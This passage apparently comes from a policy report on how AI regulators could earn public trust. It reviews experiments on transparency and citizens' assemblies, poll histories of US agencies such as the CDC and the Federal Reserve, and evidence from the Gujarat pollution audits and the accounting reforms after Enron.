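Surveys alone are weak evidence for the theory, because people who like a decision tend to call the procedure fair whatever it was. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same unwelcome result and changing only the procedure. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse did this in an experiment described by Van Dijk and Lefevere. One person divided $20 with each participant and always kept $17. Only half of the participants could say something before the decision. Those who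 had spoken thought the other person was less fair and were less satisfied with their $3 than those who had not. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that having a voice in such a situation is "not just neutral, it is deleterious".

The person with the money gained by ignoring the participants, so the result may not apply to a regulator with nothing to gain. But many people, including most of those surveyed in Britain, worry that the government will favour the technology sector when it regulates AI. A public hearing followed by a lenient ruling might look worse than no hearing to someone who expects this.

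Van Dijk and Lefevere do not compare age groups in their account of the game. Players also spend only a few minutes with a stranger, which is a poor guide to how people respond when the same regulator treats them well or badly for years.

### Whether openness makes people trust a regulator

A regulator that wants to seem fair can start by publishing and explaining its decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues tested the effect of this on 1,546 Dutch adults in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* Each participant read about one regulator, which oversaw either schools, health care or financial markets.

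A control group read only a short description of the regulator. Everyone else also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a year to improve, and then punished it. Some of these participants read nothing further. Others also learned how the regulator had decided on the punishment (through hearings, for example), why (to protect vulnerable pupils, patients or customers), or both. All participants then answered nine questions about their trust in the regulator.

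People who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The effect was small, and the text people read accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust (partial eta-squared 0.020). If the groups were equal in size, the published figures imply a gain of about a third of a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the average).

The gain was clear for the education and health inspectorates, but for the financial regulator it was small enough to be chance. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that finance may be too abstract and technical for such information to bring the regulator closer to people. Before the experiment, only 28% of participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator does, against 59% for the education inspectorate and 54% for the health inspectorate. An AI safety institute is at least as technical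 as a financial regulator and probably less familiar, so it should not expect much from publishing its decisions.

Explaining the reasons made no extra difference overall, but it did make a difference for the education inspectorate. Participants also found the inspectorate's decision the most difficult, perhaps because a heavy fine on a school takes money from its pupils. Reasons may therefore matter most when a decision obviously harms innocent people. An AI regulator would make such a decision if it withdrew a model that millions of people relied on.

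The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the control group read about no decision while everyone else read about a regulator that was patient at first and firm later. Trust may have risen because this regulator behaved sensibly. If so, a regulator that published careless decisions would lose trust, as O'Neill thinks it should. Three of the six authors worked for the regulators in the study, which gave them expert knowledge but also an interest in the outcome.

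Before reading anything, between 63% and 70% of participants trusted each regulator to do its job well. Americans' confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI is far lower, and people who start out suspicious may read the same text less generously. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues compared regulators and types of text, not age groups, and measured trust immediately after participants finished reading.

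Other experiments on openness have had inconsistent results. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues describe one about new rules of conduct at a school. Participants were more willing to accept the rules if they read the reasons for them, but not if they read about the discussions that led to them. In another, information about a local government's procedure raised trust. In two more, openness made decisions seem less legitimate, especially on contested topics, which AI regulation could easily become.

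Openness might also reassure people who never look at the information, because they know it is available. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) tested this idea in two experiments in *Latent transparency and trust in government*. The results went against their expectations, and they concluded that the popular belief that openness builds trust needs more critical examination.

Regulators can also publish information about the companies they oversee. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, an experiment with 5,303 people, found that this modestly increased trust in the industry, though the effect depended on the circumstances. An AI regulator that published companies' safety test results might therefore improve the companies' reputation slightly more than its own, which would be good only if the companies deserved it.

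### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly, or mini-public, is a group of randomly chosen people who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations, which usually do not bind the government. Assemblies seem well suited to people who feel they have no say in what the government does, as half of young Americans do, but almost nobody takes part in one. An assembly can therefore make an AI regulator more acceptable to the public only if it makes the decision seem more legitimate to people who were not there.

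Germann and colleagues tested this with 1,309 people in Ireland, where assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage have made the idea familiar. They asked participants whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then gave each one an imaginary decision that went against their view. Some participants read that no assembly had been involved. Others read that an assembly had recommended the final decision, or that it had recommended the opposite and been overruled. The final decision came either from parliament or from a referendum.

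Van Dijk and Lefevere ran a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Participants read fictional newspaper articles about a Flemish government decision to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, an assembly of 50 randomly chosen citizens had first recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. This table shows how an assembly changed participants' opinion of the decision, compared with no assembly. The dagger again marks a result that could be due to chance.

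| | Ireland, advice followed | Ireland, advice ignored | Flanders, advice followed | Flanders, advice ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fair the process was | +0.96 | +0.45 | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.58 | +0.14† | +0.45 | −0.53 |

The Irish experiment used a scale from 0 to 10 and the Flemish one a scale from 1 to 7, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. In both places, an assembly helped when the government took its advice, and it improved people's view of the process more than their willingness to accept the result. Both experiments measured that willingness only through a survey question, and no participant was asked to give up something valuable, as Anna did when she switched off her model.

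The Irish result is better evidence about unwelcome decisions, because the decision went against every participant. In Flanders, a successful assembly made the process seem fairer regardless of how much people liked the measures, but its effect on acceptance was uncertain among those who liked them least.

The two experiments found different effects when a government ignores an assembly. In Flanders, ignoring the assembly did more harm than never holding one, while in Ireland it did no harm and even made the process seem somewhat fairer. The designs may explain part of the difference. In the Irish experiment, the ignored advice always matched the participant's own view, and participants may have taken some comfort in knowing that other ordinary people agreed with them. The Flemish participants read about a government that had set up an assembly itself and then rejected its advice, which could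 easily look insincere.

If the Flemish result is right, most assemblies risk lowering support. Adopting only one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower it slightly, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this finding as exploratory. They cite an OECD count of 55 assemblies, in which governments carried out all of the recommendations in about four cases out of ten, some of them in about five, and none in about one. Germann and colleagues give the example of France, whose government rejected 53% of the recommendations of its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

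A government could avoid this danger by letting an assembly make the decision. According to *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places*, members of the public in Northern Ireland support an assembly's decisions even when they disagree with them, although people with strong ideological views are less supportive. But elected politicians there opposed giving assemblies that power and were more willing to accept recommendations, which they would be free to ignore.

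Referendums had larger effects than assemblies in the Irish experiment. They raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by 1.2, whether or not an assembly had met. No AI regulator could hold a national vote on each model it examined, but a vote on the law creating the regulator might be possible in countries that often hold referendums.

### Whether assemblies would appeal to young people

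In Ireland, an assembly improved how people judged the decision only if they had little trust in politicians. This is encouraging for efforts to reach distrustful young adults, but neither Germann and colleagues nor Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether the effects varied with age. Older people were also overrepresented in the Flemish sample and underrepresented in the Irish one.

Some direct evidence on age comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, an American scheme in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and reports to other voters. The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* summarises research that found young people trusted these panels more than older people did, and poor people trusted them more than rich people did. On average, though, respondents were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Being told how the panels worked did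 not improve their opinion, and one result suggests that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony.

Who sits in the assembly probably matters as well. *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, by Pow and his colleagues, found that people in Northern Ireland were more likely to see an assembly as legitimate if its members seemed like them. Random selection should produce a group that resembles the public, but many of the people invited do not take part. Germann (2025) tested the consequences with 1,308 people in *Mini-publics, (lack of) representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs* and found that even a small bias in an assembly's membership greatly reduced the gain in legitimacy, while a larger bias could remove it. An assembly on AI with hardly any members under 30 would be a poor way to win young people's trust, so the organisers would need to recruit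 young members deliberately, for instance by reserving places for each age group.

Meta sponsored an online public deliberation, the Community Forum, in which about 1,500 people discussed generative AI chatbots. The forum was far larger than the imaginary Flemish assembly, but Meta had a direct interest in the subject. Few young Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so many might doubt Meta's motives. The Flemish result suggests they would also want to see Meta act on advice that cost it money.

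### From a short text to years of experience

Participants in these experiments gave their opinions within minutes of reading a text, and many had not taken it in. In the Irish experiment, 22% could not correctly recall whether an assembly had been involved, and 40% got the final decision wrong. The results were similar among people who remembered everything, so inattention does not explain them. But people pay even less attention to most real decisions by regulators, and many would never hear that an assembly had met.

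A single decision also seems to change people's opinion of that decision much more than their trust in the institution behind it. When the Flemish government ignored its assembly's advice, perceived fairness fell by 0.64 points, but general trust in the government fell by only 0.24. When it followed the advice, general trust did not clearly rise. In Easton's terms, the experiment mostly affected specific support, but a new AI regulator needs to build diffuse support.

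Small effects might accumulate if a regulator treated people fairly for many years, or they might fade between decisions. According to *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review of research on assemblies, it is unclear how long even participants' changes in attitude last, or how far they spread to the wider public. Bad experiences might accumulate too. Germann and colleagues found no harm from one ignored recommendation, but they warn that a government that repeatedly overruled its assemblies could provoke a backlash. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

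## Public oversight bodies that kept or lost trust

Pollsters have tracked opinion of some agencies for more than twenty years, through disasters, mistakes and changes of president, whereas an experiment measures reactions to one decision within a few minutes. Trust figures from more than one date exist for five American institutions that make technical judgements most people cannot check: the National Weather Service, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Federal Reserve (the central bank), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Supreme Court. Of these, only the Weather Service has clearly kept the goodwill of most people in both parties.

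### Five institutions and the events that tested them

The president nominates the leaders of four of these institutions, and the Senate has to confirm them. The Weather Service belongs to a larger agency, whose officials choose its director. The designs differ more in other respects:

| | Who can remove its leaders | Who pays | Main power | What it publishes | How it corrects errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
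| Weather Service | The Department of Commerce | Congress | Issues forecasts and warnings | Forecasts and weather data | Issues a new forecast |
| Federal Reserve | The president, but only "for cause" | Itself, mainly from interest on its bonds | Sets interest rates and supervises banks | Minutes and economic forecasts | Changes course at a later meeting |
| CDC | The president, at will | Congress | Mostly gives advice | Disease data and recommendations | Revises its advice |
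| FDA | The president, at will | Congress, plus fees from companies | Decides which medicines companies may sell | Its reviews of approved medicines | Changes warnings or withdraws approval |
| Supreme Court | Congress, by impeachment | Congress | Makes binding rulings | Written opinions in major cases | Overrules its earlier decisions |

In July 2025, floods in Texas killed more than 130 people, and critics asked whether staff cuts had weakened the National Weather Service's warnings. In a survey published the next month, Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans viewed the service favourably, including 75% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. A year later the figure was 72%. Two surveys are a short record, but very few federal agencies are this popular with both parties.

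The Federal Reserve has lost trust twice. In 2003, 53% of Americans said it was doing an excellent or good job, but Gallup found that only 30% did in July 2009, after the financial crisis. Its rating had recovered to 48% by 2019 (Gallup, 2021). Inflation then surged. The Federal Reserve at first expected the surge to pass quickly, but inflation reached 9% in 2022. The Federal Reserve's rating dropped to 36% in 2023 and 32% in 2024 (Gallup, 2024), although inflation was back below 3% by the 2024 poll. Prices had stayed high, and shoppers may notice how high prices are more than how fast they are rising.

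Confidence in the Supreme Court has roughly halved since 1998. Gallup names the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, as one of the causes. In Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), 75% of registered voters aged 18 to 34 said a 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution was dangerous, compared with 57% of all registered voters. Some of young people's low confidence in the Court may therefore come from objections to its decisions rather than a general suspicion of courts.

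The COVID-19 pandemic tested both the CDC and the FDA. The table shows the share of Americans who told Gallup that each agency was doing an excellent or good job, with NASA and the Postal Service for comparison. The 2026 figures come from Adkins (2026), *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*.

| Excellent or good job (%) | 2019 | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDC | 64 | 40 | 31 | 26 |
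| FDA | 44 | 40 | 27 | 25 |
| NASA | 60 | 60 | 48 | 53 |
| Postal Service | 74 | 57 | – | 58 |

Trust in the CDC fell 24 points between 2019 and 2021, while trust in the FDA fell only four. The CDC's advice on masks, schools and distancing affected daily life more directly than the FDA's decisions about whether companies could sell vaccines. The FDA also started with less trust to lose. Trust in the FDA fell sharply later, after the change of president in 2025.

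### How the CDC lost one party and then the other

Before the pandemic, the CDC was more popular with Republicans than with the public as a whole. In 2019, 70% of Republicans gave it a good rating. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026) quotes the president of KFF, a health policy research organisation, as saying that 90% of Republicans and 85% of all Americans trusted the agency in early 2020. The CDC had also recovered from an earlier failure. Its rating fell from 60% in 2013 to 50% in November 2014, just after two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, but rose to 66% by 2017.

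By 2021, only 16% of Republicans rated the CDC well in Gallup's polling. By then, the country had been through more than a year of the pandemic, and a Democrat had replaced a Republican as president. Gallup has no figure for 2020, so its polls cannot separate their effects.

Other polls differ on how much trust the CDC lost in those years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) examines two long series. In one, from a group of universities, trust in the CDC to "do the right thing" about the coronavirus fell by nearly 20 points before 2023. In the other, Annenberg's own, confidence that the CDC was giving trustworthy information about COVID-19 hardly changed. Annenberg points to differences in the questions and samples. Timing probably matters too, because the universities began asking in April 2020 and Annenberg a year later, when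 many people had already made up their minds. In both series, trust was fairly stable in 2023 and 2024.

The second collapse began when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that confidence in the CDC as a source of public health information fell from 72% in September 2024 to 67% in February 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines, became health secretary only that February, so this first drop probably had more to do with the change of president than with any decision by the new leadership.

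In June, Kennedy removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, accusing them of conflicts of interest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that Kennedy called the removals necessary to restore public confidence. By mid-August, confidence in the CDC was 64%. Later that month, the administration fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, and the chief medical officer resigned. Between October and January, the government cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

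Two poll questions can be used to compare the parties over this period. Gallup asks whether the CDC is doing a good job, and KFF asks whether people trust it for reliable information about vaccines. KFF's figures for 2023 come from TechTarget, those for April 2025 come from the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*, and the latest come from KFF (2026).

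| Positive view of the CDC (%) | Under Biden | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, Democrats | 65 (2024) | 34 (September) | 20 (September) |
| Gallup, Republicans | 19 (2024) | 29 (September) | 32 (September) |
| KFF, Democrats | 88 (September 2023) | about 70 (April) | 55 (January) |
| KFF, Republicans | 40 (September 2023) | 51 (April) | 43 (January) |

On Gallup's question, the new leadership lost 45 points among Democrats and gained 13 among Republicans. On KFF's question, it lost 33 points among Democrats and gained three among Republicans. The Republican gain had been larger in the first months, but most of it disappeared. A government that replaces an agency's leaders to win back its critics may therefore lose far more supporters than it gains.

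KFF also asked directly about the new vaccine schedule, which Kennedy had said would rebuild trust. Among people who had heard about it, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Even supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement divided almost evenly, with 28% trusting the agencies more and 27% less. People are not always good at explaining their own opinions, and Democrats who already disliked Kennedy may have used the question to say so. Dislike of Kennedy is less likely to explain the split among his supporters.

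Trust in the FDA changed in a similar way. According to KFF polls reported by WYDaily (2025), the share of Democrats who trusted its vaccine information fell from 86% to 67% between September 2023 and April 2025, while the share of Republicans rose from 42% to 52%. By summer 2026, KFF found that the parties had almost converged, with 52% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusting the agency for health information in general, well below Democrats' 2023 level of trust in its vaccine information.

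The latest polls disagree about which party now trusts the CDC more:

| Question, 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it provide reliable health information? (KFF) | 58 | 49 |
| Is it trustworthy? (YouGov) | 51 | 33 |
| Do you trust its health recommendations? (Harvard) | 34 | 67 |
| Is it doing an excellent or good job? (Gallup) | 20 | 32 |

The second row comes from YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) and the third from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026). Democrats are the more trusting party on questions about the agency or its information, but the less trusting on questions about its recommendations and performance, for which its current leaders are responsible. Many Democrats may still believe in the institution but reject the people who run it, as Anna did with her regulator.

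Annenberg's February 2026 survey supports this reading. Among all adults, 67% were confident that career scientists at the federal health agencies were giving the public trustworthy information, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. In the Harvard poll, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations, and 60% agreed that the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes, which is a complaint about throughput legitimacy.

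Americans still trusted medical advice in general as their confidence in the CDC fell. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that confidence in the CDC dropped from 72% in September 2024 to 61% in August 2026, while confidence in people's own doctor or nurse was almost unchanged, at 87% in August 2026. This is evidence against a suggestion Marty Makary made while running the FDA, that trust in the agencies was falling because trust in doctors and hospitals was falling too.

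Many people have shifted their trust to other bodies. In an Annenberg survey, 42% said they would accept the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice if it disagreed with the CDC about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, while 11% would accept the CDC's. Trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66% in a year on Harvard's question, although the new federal leaders do not run them. Loss of trust in a national body may spread to local bodies that do similar work.

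### Young adults and the same agencies

YouGov's February 2026 survey of 1,063 adult citizens reports results by age group. The figures below are the percentage who called each agency trustworthy minus the percentage who called it untrustworthy. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is the Weather Service's parent agency.

| Net trust (points) | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
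| Environmental Protection Agency | 29 | 12 | −3 | −2 |
| CDC | 24 | 7 | −2 | −4 |
| National Institutes of Health | 24 | 11 | −2 | −5 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 22 | 4 | −1 | 15 |
| NOAA | 22 | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| NASA | 33 | 34 | 40 | 55 |

The youngest adults trusted the two health agencies, the environmental regulator and the statistics office more than any other age group did. They trusted the weather and space agencies less than any other group did. The result for the health agencies is surprising because Gallup found young people less confident in "the medical system".

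Young people's party leanings only partly explain why they rated the CDC more highly than older people did. By a rough calculation from Harvard's party figures, the CDC's net score among people under 30 would have been about 9, rather than 24, if young Democrats, Republicans and independents had rated it as older people with the same affiliation did. Black and Hispanic Americans also rated the CDC more highly than white Americans did, and they make up a larger share of young people than of older people.

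Young people were also less likely to have an opinion. Among those under 30, 26% answered "don't know" about the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with 9% of people aged 65 and over. For the CDC, the shares were 13% and 3%. Their higher net trust therefore comes largely from less distrust. Only 20% of them called the CDC untrustworthy, compared with 40% of the oldest group. The shares who called it trustworthy were closer, at 44% and 37%.

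YouGov interviewed only about 265 people under 30, who belonged to a panel that anyone can join, and its detailed figures are from a single date. These figures cannot show whether young people trusted the CDC more than older people did before 2025, or whether they will continue to. But they are direct evidence against the idea that young Americans distrust every expert body more than older Americans do.

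### Does any feature protect trust?

The Federal Reserve and the Supreme Court have the strongest legal independence of the five institutions. Fed governors can serve for 14 years, justices serve for life, and a president cannot dismiss them just because he or she dislikes their decisions. Both institutions still lost trust, while the Weather Service kept it without these protections.

Independence may still prevent the loss of trust that can follow when a president replaces an agency's leaders. A president could replace the CDC's leaders within months, and Democrats' trust in the agency fell quickly when that happened. A new president cannot replace the Supreme Court's justices in that way. But independence did not protect the Court from anger at its rulings, or the Federal Reserve from blame for high prices.

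People seem to value independence in principle. In the Yale poll, 55% of registered voters disagreed that presidents should have the authority to control independent financial regulators. People are much less sure that agencies are independent in practice. In April 2026, KFF found that 40% of Americans had at least some confidence in the CDC to act without interference from outside interests, and 36% said the same of the FDA.

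A public body can lose trust even if it only reports facts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs and measures prices but makes no rules. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed its commissioner on the day of a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. YouGov found that the share of Democrats who trusted federal economic data fell from 54% in March 2025 to 22% in early 2026, while 67% of Republicans trusted it.

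The question was about data from "the federal government", so the answers partly reflect Democrats' opinion of the president. When YouGov asked about the bureau by name, 27% of Democrats called it trustworthy and 22% untrustworthy, with the rest neutral or unsure. Their trust in the bureau was weak but had not collapsed. People dispute even carefully collected facts when a political argument depends on them, and trust also fell in government figures that have little to do with the economy. The share of Americans who considered federal data on ocean temperatures trustworthy dropped from 45% to 33% in the same year.

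The Weather Service is the best example of a body whose competence people can see for themselves, and aviation offers another. In January 2025, a military helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In a poll taken soon afterwards, confidence in air travel and in the agencies responsible for its safety had slipped only a little from the year before (Sanders, 2025). Americans could weigh the accident against years of safe flights. Gallup reports that the job rating of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, rose from below 35% in September 2025 to 43% a year later, placing it among the three highest-rated agencies in the poll.

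Visible performance does not always protect an agency's rating. Anyone can watch a NASA rocket launch succeed or fail, yet the agency's rating dropped from 60% in 2021 to 48% in 2025 before partly recovering. Annenberg found that confidence in NASA's information about climate change and health fell from 77% in July 2024 to 65% in August 2025. A good record in space apparently does not protect NASA when it reports on a subject that divides the parties. Visible performance can also lower a rating. The Postal Service's fell 17 points between 2019 and 2021, when many people's letters arrived late.

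The CDC admitted mistakes in both the Ebola and Covid-19 crises. In 2014, its director publicly regretted not having sent a larger team to the Dallas hospital at once, and the agency's rating recovered within three years. In August 2022, a later director said the CDC had made serious mistakes during the pandemic and announced a reorganisation. Its rating was 41% the next month and in 2023, and 40% in 2024.

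Admitting error clearly did not repair the damage by itself in these cases. It may still have helped, because nobody knows what the ratings would have been without it. The cases also differ in that the Ebola outbreak in the United States ended within weeks, while the argument over the pandemic lasted longer. An admission can even give critics material, because a careful correction can look like manipulation to people who don't know that corrections are normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its job figures as more employers reply to its survey, and Trump cited large revisions as a reason to distrust it.

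*Low political salience.* People have little reason to take sides over an agency they rarely think about. The CDC was fairly obscure before 2020, and both parties liked it. The statistics office was even more obscure until its commissioner's dismissal became front-page news. Both agencies lost their obscurity just when they most needed trust, so obscurity seems to delay a test of trust without helping an agency pass it. An AI regulator also can't be designed to stay obscure if it has to rule on products that millions of people use.

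Party control explains the recent swings better than any of these features. When a Democrat was president in 2022, Gallup found that Democrats rated every agency in its poll much more positively than Republicans did. Under Trump, Republicans now rate most of them more positively than Democrats do. But party control does not explain why the Federal Reserve's ratings fell during the financial crisis, or why only 32% of Republicans rate the CDC well now that their party runs it. Some of the trust lost in the pandemic has not returned under either party.

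### The trouble with learning from successful agencies

People who want to learn why some agencies succeed usually start with the ones that survived, which can make an ordinary feature look like the cause of success. Suppose 40 technical agencies are legally independent and 30 of them lose the public's trust. Someone who studies the ten that kept it will find that all ten were independent and may recommend independence, although three-quarters of the independent agencies lost trust. Some failures are also forgotten. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology and had no power to make rules. Congress closed it in 1995, and few people would now think to include it in a comparison.

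Two popular models for AI oversight are Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB describes its main work as finding the probable causes of crashes and recommending ways to prevent more, though it also hears pilots' appeals against penalties. Specialists admire both bodies, but that is not evidence of public trust. Neither Pew's list of 12 federal agencies nor YouGov's list of 25 includes the NTSB, and most Americans may think well of it or may never have thought about it.

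Choosing only agencies with poll data creates the opposite bias. Pollsters tend to ask about agencies that are large or in the news, and agencies are often in the news because of a dispute. An agency that kept public trust for decades without drawing attention might have no poll data, so the five institutions probably make losing trust look more common than it is.

They also amount to fewer than five independent tests. All are American, and the ratings of six agencies fell significantly in a single Gallup poll in 2025. If one change of president lowered all six ratings, those agencies are closer to one case than to six. Comparing the five can disprove the claim that a feature always protects trust, because one clear counterexample is enough, but it cannot show how much a feature helps on average.

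### Which lessons could apply to AI

The CDC's experience with changes of leadership probably applies to AI oversight bodies, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. If a new president dismissed the head of an AI safety institute and reversed its advice, the other party's supporters might stop trusting the institute within months, and trust might not rise enough among the president's own supporters to make up for the loss. Fixed terms could slow this down, as could staggering them so that no president could replace everyone at once.

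The gap between career scientists and agency leaders suggests another precaution. An AI regulator could publish its technical staff's findings separately from its leaders' decisions, with a written explanation whenever the two differ. People who distrusted the leaders would still have a reason to believe the findings, and leaders would find it harder to overrule the staff quietly. However, Annenberg measured that 24-point gap during an open conflict between political appointees and scientists, and it might be much smaller in normal times.

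Other parts of the record depend on conditions that don't exist in AI. When Americans lost faith in the CDC's advice, they could turn to medical associations with long-established reputations and to doctors they knew. AI has no professional body of similar standing, so an AI regulator that lost the public's trust might leave people without another trusted source of advice.

Settled knowledge also limits the harm done when people distrust a health agency. In KFF's January 2026 poll, fewer than half of Americans trusted the CDC on vaccines, but 82% were confident that the polio vaccine was safe for children, and 81% were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was. At least eight in ten people in each party agreed. Only 48% were confident in the much newer COVID-19 vaccine, including 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. Decades of experience with the older vaccines gave people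 reason to trust them without relying on the agency. A newly released AI model is much more like the COVID-19 vaccine, so opinions of its safety may depend heavily on which party people support and whom they believe.

Aviation's advantages may be the hardest to copy. People agree on what counts as a plane crash, and the number of crashes is public, but many feared harms from AI, such as unfair hiring decisions or a gradual loss of jobs, have no agreed count. Because an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, investigators can spend a year or more on one accident and still produce findings that make later flights safer. AI companies often replace a model within months, so an AI investigation that took as long might finish after people had stopped using the model.

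## Private auditors paid by the companies they check

A new president cannot dismiss a private auditor's staff, so private auditors avoid one cause of the CDC's troubles. But in most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. An auditor who reports problems may lose the work to one who doesn't, so auditors have a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes them. Anyone who knows this has reason to discount a favourable report, because the company may have passed only because it chose a lenient auditor.

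### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its polluting factories have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three consecutive years, and a false report could end an auditor's career.

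Yet hardly anyone believed the reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

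With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tried a different system for two years. They took 473 factories, chose about half at random and changed the rules for those:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
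- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old rules understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The new rules raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed at least half of the gap.

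About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old rules. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for serious violations and owners now expected it to learn about them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while average pay rose by only 21,000 rupees.

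The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would help little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients.

Duflo and colleagues tested whether audit reports were trustworthy by comparing them with actual pollution. Their results don't show whether people living near the factories trusted the audits more, and residents who never heard about the new rules would have had no reason to change their minds.

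### Accountants after Enron

When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investors learned that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped to design, for a client it could not easily afford to lose.

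The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under government supervision that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but the act did not require this.

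Gallup's polls recorded a sharp fall in the profession's reputation and a quick recovery. The first row below comes from *Gallup poll shows profession's image recovering strongly* (2003) and the other two from CPA Trendlines' *Gallup* (2005).

| Share of Americans (%) | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive view of the accounting industry | 47 | 31 | 45 | – |
| Accountants have high ethical standards | 41 | 32 | – | 39 |
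| Business executives have high ethical standards | 25 | 16 | – | 16 |

Gallup attributed the initial fall to news coverage of Enron, because both professions' ratings had been steady from 2000 to 2001. It is less clear that the reform caused the recovery. By August 2003, about a year after the act became law, the industry's image had nearly recovered, but the PCAOB had barely begun its work. Congress's action may have reassured people, or the scandal may have dropped out of the news. The act also made executives more accountable, but their ratings did not recover.

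Auditors' reputation has improved more clearly than their work. Brundage and colleagues report that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found carelessness and a box-ticking approach that can miss serious problems. Few people outside finance are likely to read those findings. A more recent Gallup survey placed accounting among the five most popular of 25 industries, with 41% of adults viewing it positively. However, CPA Trendlines' *Accounting Industry Buoyed by Positive Image* says the public knows or cares little about the profession. Many people also believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only "reasonable assurance". Some of the public's trust is therefore based on a misunderstanding that another large fraud could expose.

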